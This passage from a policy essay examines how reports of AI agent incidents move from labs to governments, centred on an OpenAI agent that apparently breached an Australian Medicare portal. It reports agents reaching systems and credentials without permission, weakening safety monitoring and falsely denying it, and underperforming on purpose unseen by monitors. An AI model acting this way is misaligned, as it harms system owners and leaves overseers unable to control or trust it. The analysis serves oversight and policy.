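| From then until the prime minister's office knew | September 11 to about September 19 | 7.5 days | Government handling |

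The longest delay occurred because OpenAI didn't know about the breach, although it could have found out sooner. The company found the breach while searching "billions of agent evaluation and training runs" from earlier months. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), it started that search because of the Hugging Face breach in July. The evidence had been in OpenAI's records since June, but nobody had looked for it. The documents show only that OpenAI had recorded the June breach by August 12, so it may have found out a little earlier. If so, some of the 54 days should be added to the 29 in which it knew about the breach and didn't disclose it.

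OpenAI says it waited those 29 days so that it could finish investigating and give agencies a detailed account. It now accepts that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner, which would have let Australia have them in August. The report was still preliminary and contained a mistake after the month's delay, although waiting can make a report more accurate. The September email stated that OpenAI had found no evidence of the model accessing credentials, such as passwords or keys, but in a public post later that month, OpenAI said that the model had retrieved some.

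OpenAI sent the email at 2:42 a.m. Canberra time to an address for the public to report security flaws. Services Australia's security staff checked that inbox once a day and saw the message at 2:12 p.m. the next day, a Friday. They began testing the flaw on Monday and confirmed it on Tuesday, September 15. Bot Mutiny reports that Services Australia that same day told the Australian Signals Directorate, which handles national cybersecurity and signals intelligence. The prime minister's office, the national cybersecurity coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute did not learn of the breach until nine days after the email arrived.

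A shortage of staff is at most part of the explanation, because Services Australia has a security operations center that works around the clock. The way OpenAI presented the breach may have mattered more. Its email described a "security vulnerability", and the agency treated it as one, confirming the flaw and fixing it. That was sensible, but it was more important that an AI agent had broken into a government system without anyone telling it to, and the AI Safety Institute was the obvious body to examine that.

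OpenAI's email also offered a briefing. Services Australia first contacted the company for details on September 22, 12 days after the email. Fortune's *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that the government wasn't confident it knew what the agent had done until officials held a technical briefing with OpenAI that day. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public two days later.

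Outsiders still can't say exactly what happened. Neither OpenAI nor the government has released the agent's logs. Bot Mutiny cites The Record, a cybersecurity news site, which analyzed archived copies of the portal and found that an upgrade in March 2025 had enabled guest access. Some of the agent's actions may therefore have been open to any visitor. But The Record published its analysis before OpenAI said that the model had run commands and retrieved credentials, both of which go well beyond guest access.

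The direct harm seems to have been minor. The portal held totals rather than patients' records, and Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles said the data the agent took was "not particularly sensitive". Services Australia's failure to notice the breach for nearly three months is more worrying. Hugging Face discovered its intruders itself, and Services Australia also had its own server to examine.

### What a lab finds when it looks back

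The Medicare portal was one of several discoveries. Fortune reported in October, in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, that OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving by October 16. Most dated from May or June. On October 20, the company described two more recent cases, in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One of those agents then falsely denied doing so. By the time California sued in November, 27 cases were public, and OpenAI had told the state's investigators about more than 80.

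In the two best-known cases, OpenAI's monitoring did not alert the company in time to stop the agent. OpenAI says it learned of the Hugging Face attack from the victim, and it found the Medicare breach by searching old records. Transluce, an outside nonprofit lab, also found signs that in May and June, agents it linked to OpenAI had probed the Institute of Health and Welfare and two American sites. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI told The Record that much of this activity overlapped with cases it was already reviewing.

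Searching billions of runs is hard even for a lab that wants to find everything. Suppose Pelham has two billion runs on file and uses a program to flag suspicious ones. If the program wrongly flags one harmless run in 100,000, it produces 20,000 false alarms. At 15 minutes each, a team of ten could check them in about three months. If it wrongly flags one in 1,000, the same team would need 25 years. So Pelham will use the setting that flags fewer runs, which will also miss more of the real escapes. It can then truthfully report every incident it found without knowing how many it missed.

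A regulator could estimate that number by having a second team search the same records independently. Suppose Pelham finds 80 incidents and the second team finds 40, of which 32 are also on Pelham's list. Pelham has then found 32 of the second team's 40, or 80%. If it found 80% of all incidents, there are about 100, and both teams missed about 12. Ecologists use this method to estimate animal populations. The estimate would probably be too low, because both teams are likely to find the obvious cases and miss the subtle ones, but the official would still learn much more from it than from a count of 80 alone.

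Some misbehavior leaves little evidence for a lab to find. OpenAI reported in November that one of its models had deliberately done worse work than it could on some tasks without saying so in its output, and that the company's monitors mostly missed this. A break-in at least leaves a trace on someone else's server, whereas deliberately poor work can look like an ordinary failure. The lab would then have no reason to report it as an incident, and might even record it as the limit of what the model can do.

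### Why a test result is a minimum

A capability report based on sound tests gives a lower bound on what a model can do, because a model that failed a test might have passed with other testers, different tools or more time. If a test is flawed, the score can also be too high, for example because the model saw the answers during training. OpenAI guarded against this by testing Astra on more recent software flaws.

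Chance is one reason a model can do more than its score indicates. Suppose Pelham's model breaks into a certain kind of server on 2% of its attempts. If Pelham tests it with 20 attempts, there is about a two in three chance that it will fail every time and Pelham will report a score of zero. But a criminal who lets it try 100 times has an 87% chance of getting in at least once. If the model fails all 20 attempts, the official can't rule out a success rate of up to about 14% with the usual 95% confidence. Pelham could narrow this range cheaply by running the test 500 times.

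More attempts don't help if the testers use the model badly. Someone may later find a better prompt, give the model better software tools or have several copies work together, and outsiders who get access may have years to try. The model may also detect that it is being tested and perform below its ability. However large the testing budget, the results are only a lower bound on what the model can do, though a serious effort makes large surprises less likely.

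The official could learn a good deal from how the score changed as the testers worked. If Pelham's model succeeded seven times after a day of preparation, eleven after a week and twelve after a month, more work probably wouldn't change the result much. If it succeeded seven, eleven and seventeen times, the testers had stopped while the score was still rising. A report that gives only the final number leaves this out, and Pelham could easily add the earlier scores because its testers would have them anyway.

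Measuring the best models is also becoming more expensive. METR evaluates models partly by their time horizon, the length of task a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026) reports that this figure is doubling about every 3.6 months on mostly software tasks. It was about an hour in March 2025, and by November 2026 public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks.

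To find out how long a task takes a person, someone has to do it. Having three people do each of 50 tasks that take 27 hours would require about 4,000 hours of skilled work, or two years for one person. If the trend continued for a year, tasks at the limit of what models can do would take a person about 270 hours, and the same exercise would take one person 20 years. Testers can use fewer tasks or estimate the times, but the results then become less certain just as models become more capable. On METR's coding and optimization tasks, the models it tested usually match or beat the skilled people it tested. Once a model does that, comparing models with those people no longer shows how much better the next one is.

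Capability reports also go out of date. At METR's rate, the time horizon grows by a factor of about 1.8 in three months, so by the time a lab files its next quarterly report, the previous one may describe a model the lab's engineers no longer use. A regulator could ask for an update whenever a lab starts using a clearly stronger model. That would be more useful than another calendar deadline, although the lab would have to judge what counts as clearly stronger.

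### What the receiving offices can do

The offices that receive these reports have very different powers. California's Office of Emergency Services mainly prepares for disasters such as earthquakes and wildfires. SB 53 requires it to set up a way for labs and the public to report critical safety incidents. It must review what labs send and may review what the public sends. It doesn't test models, and the attorney general enforces the law. If Pelham reported that its model had spent an hour outside its test environment, the office could read the report and pass it on, but it would need outside help to work out why the model behaved as it did.

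The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has the expertise California's office lacks, but it has no power over the labs. It has also had little money. Its predecessor's $10 million budget in 2024 would pay for about 40 people at $250,000 each, with nothing left for computing. The center can therefore probably study a few models well, but would struggle to also follow up incidents at every lab.

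The EU's AI Office has the strongest legal powers. It can demand documents, evaluate models itself and order companies to restrict or withdraw them. The European Commission put the office's staff at more than 125 in 2025, including lawyers, economists and administrators as well as technical specialists. Not all of them work on the most capable models, and the office has to help carry out the rest of a broad law. The office's powers are also of doubtful use against a model that a lab keeps to itself.

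Elsewhere, testers rarely have this authority. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, studied laws, guidance and national strategies in twenty places without a frontier lab of their own, including the EU. Almost none of the evaluation bodies that governments had set up had power to act on their findings. Outside the EU, none of the jurisdictions legally required developers to evaluate their models. Only 22% of the provisions studied were in binding law.

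Schwab and colleagues also found that four in five of the bodies involved had mandates older than general-purpose AI, and that reporting duties mostly use channels from other areas of law. The Medicare email shows how that can go wrong, because it went to an inbox for software flaws and reached people who were good at fixing them. A privacy regulator would probably have first asked whether the agent had seen patients' records, and might have closed the case on learning that it hadn't. An existing office can still be a good recipient if its staff know which reports to pass on the same day, and to whom.

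### Who may see a report

Whether a regulator can pass a report on depends partly on the law. SB 53 permits California to share incident reports with other agencies but doesn't require it to. Officials who share them must give serious weight to the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security. The EU may share confidential information with a foreign regulator only if the two have a confidentiality arrangement. A cautious official in either place can easily decide that sending nothing is safest.

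Australia limits how agencies can use some of the information they receive. When a company voluntarily tells the Australian Signals Directorate about a cyberattack, regulators generally can't, by law, use the information against the company. This resembles the immunity for American pilots. Agencies can still work together on the attack itself, so limiting the use of a report as evidence seems less harmful than limiting who may read it.

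Agencies can often share the useful part of a report without the sensitive part. According to OpenAI, agents found an exposed access key for a reporting system at Victoria's health department and used it to retrieve survey statistics. An official could warn the operators of every government website to look for exposed keys without naming OpenAI or revealing anything about its model. This warning would also be the quickest to send, since officials wouldn't need to know why the agents did it.

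### Reports that nobody puts together

OpenAI notified Australian agencies in stages. Its review covered four systems, two federal and two state. It told Services Australia and the Victorian health department on September 10, the New South Wales crime statistics bureau on September 18, and the Institute of Health and Welfare on September 24, after the prime minister had announced the Medicare breach.

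OpenAI has said that the incident at the institute didn't meet its thresholds for disclosure, because the data its agents obtained seemed to be public and their attempts to get around access controls had failed. It hasn't published those thresholds. A failed attempt to get restricted data from a statistics agency looks minor on its own, but according to the Medicare timeline, the agent turned to the portal after failing at the institute, which makes the failure an early sign of how it behaved when a site refused it. That connection would be harder to see if different people reviewed the two events.

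Schwab and colleagues examined twenty jurisdictions and found no mechanism for adding up related incidents that are each too small to report, and no duty to report near misses. They cite another study that found the same gaps in SB 53. So if three labs each had a minor escape through the same software flaw, no law they examined would require anyone to connect the three.

California's anonymized summaries should help researchers see broad trends, but an annual report comes too late to warn another lab about a flaw. The summaries will also cover only incidents that met SB 53's threshold for reporting.

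Combining reports also requires common units. According to Schwab and colleagues, Britain's AI Security Institute recorded 19 cases of agents taking unsanctioned action in ten evaluation runs. OpenAI reported more than 80 losses of control and reviewed billions of runs. These rates don't show whose agents were more dangerous, because one of the institute's runs may contain thousands of what OpenAI would call runs, and the institute was testing what agents would do in difficult conditions. An official comparing labs would need to know how many agents each lab ran, for how long and with what access, and how thoroughly it searched the records.

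If a government received a few hundred serious reports a year, two or three analysts could handle them, provided they were allowed to read them all. They could keep a single list of the model, method and target in each report, and call a lab when a new report resembled an earlier one. The same analysts would be much less useful if each worked in a different agency and could see only that agency's reports.

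### Australia's answer

The Australian government commissioned a rapid review in September and published its 18 recommendations on November 10. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the government accepted all of them but did not release the review itself. Albanese suggested this was for national security reasons. The government plans a new AI safety regulator that could impose large penalties on companies that break safety rules, refuse independent checks or fail to report cyber incidents to the government quickly. The AI Safety Institute would carry out the checks. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where the government would find people able to do this work.

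The third recommendation, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026), is that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", including reports of misaligned behavior and cyber incidents involving agents. Albanese went further and said that companies would have to report. The duty will be part of a bill the government plans to introduce in 2027, according to *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026), a Reuters story in The Express Tribune.

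OpenAI and Anthropic both told parliament that they would welcome a law requiring them to report breaches by their agents, and acknowledged that such reporting is currently voluntary. They risked little by supporting the idea after such a public failure, but their support makes it harder for either company to oppose the bill later.

Australia hasn't set a reporting deadline or said when the reporting period would start. The table applies a hypothetical deadline of 72 hours after a lab discovers a breach to the Medicare case. It first assumes the government handles the report as it did in September, and then assumes a staffed office informs the prime minister's office within a day.

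| Delay, in days | What happened | 72-hour duty | 72-hour duty and a staffed office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breach to discovery | 54 | 54 | 54 |
| Discovery to report | 29 | 3 | 3 |
| Report to prime minister's office | 9 | 9 | 1 |
| Total | 92 | 66 | 58 |

The reporting duty would have cut the delay by 26 days, all from the period when OpenAI knew and hadn't told Australia. It might have cut nothing if the deadline had run only from the end of OpenAI's investigation. Having a proper recipient for the report would have saved another eight days, and the government could arrange one now without waiting for parliament. A duty to report what a lab has discovered can't directly shorten the first 54 days, before OpenAI knew.

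Independent experts inside the labs might shorten these delays. Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026) reports that a parliamentary committee recommended in October that such experts report safety findings and incidents to the government. Experts in place in June could have asked why nobody was searching the records. But a few experts can't read billions of runs, so they would mainly be useful for checking how well the lab's own search worked. Live monitoring would help more. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told the committee that the company had added monitoring that lets staff stop training if a model goes online in a way it shouldn't. If that works, the company could learn of such breaches within minutes instead of weeks.

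Two of the review's other recommendations could affect how hard labs look for incidents. The fourth proposes legal protection for companies that disclose incidents and near misses, similar to Australia's existing limits on how reports of cyberattacks can be used. Under the eighth, officials would consider making it a crime for a company to fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harm that its model then causes. A lab that expected prosecution would have a stronger reason to prevent breaches, but also a reason not to search its old records for past ones. OpenAI found the Medicare breach through such a search, after the agent had left and when Australia had shown no sign of noticing.

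The bill could deal with this by requiring labs to search their records on a fixed schedule. It could waive penalties for past breaches that a lab finds and promptly reports, unless the lab had been reckless, and keep them for a lab that skips the search. The new regulator could check that a search took place much more easily than it could prove what a skipped search would have found.
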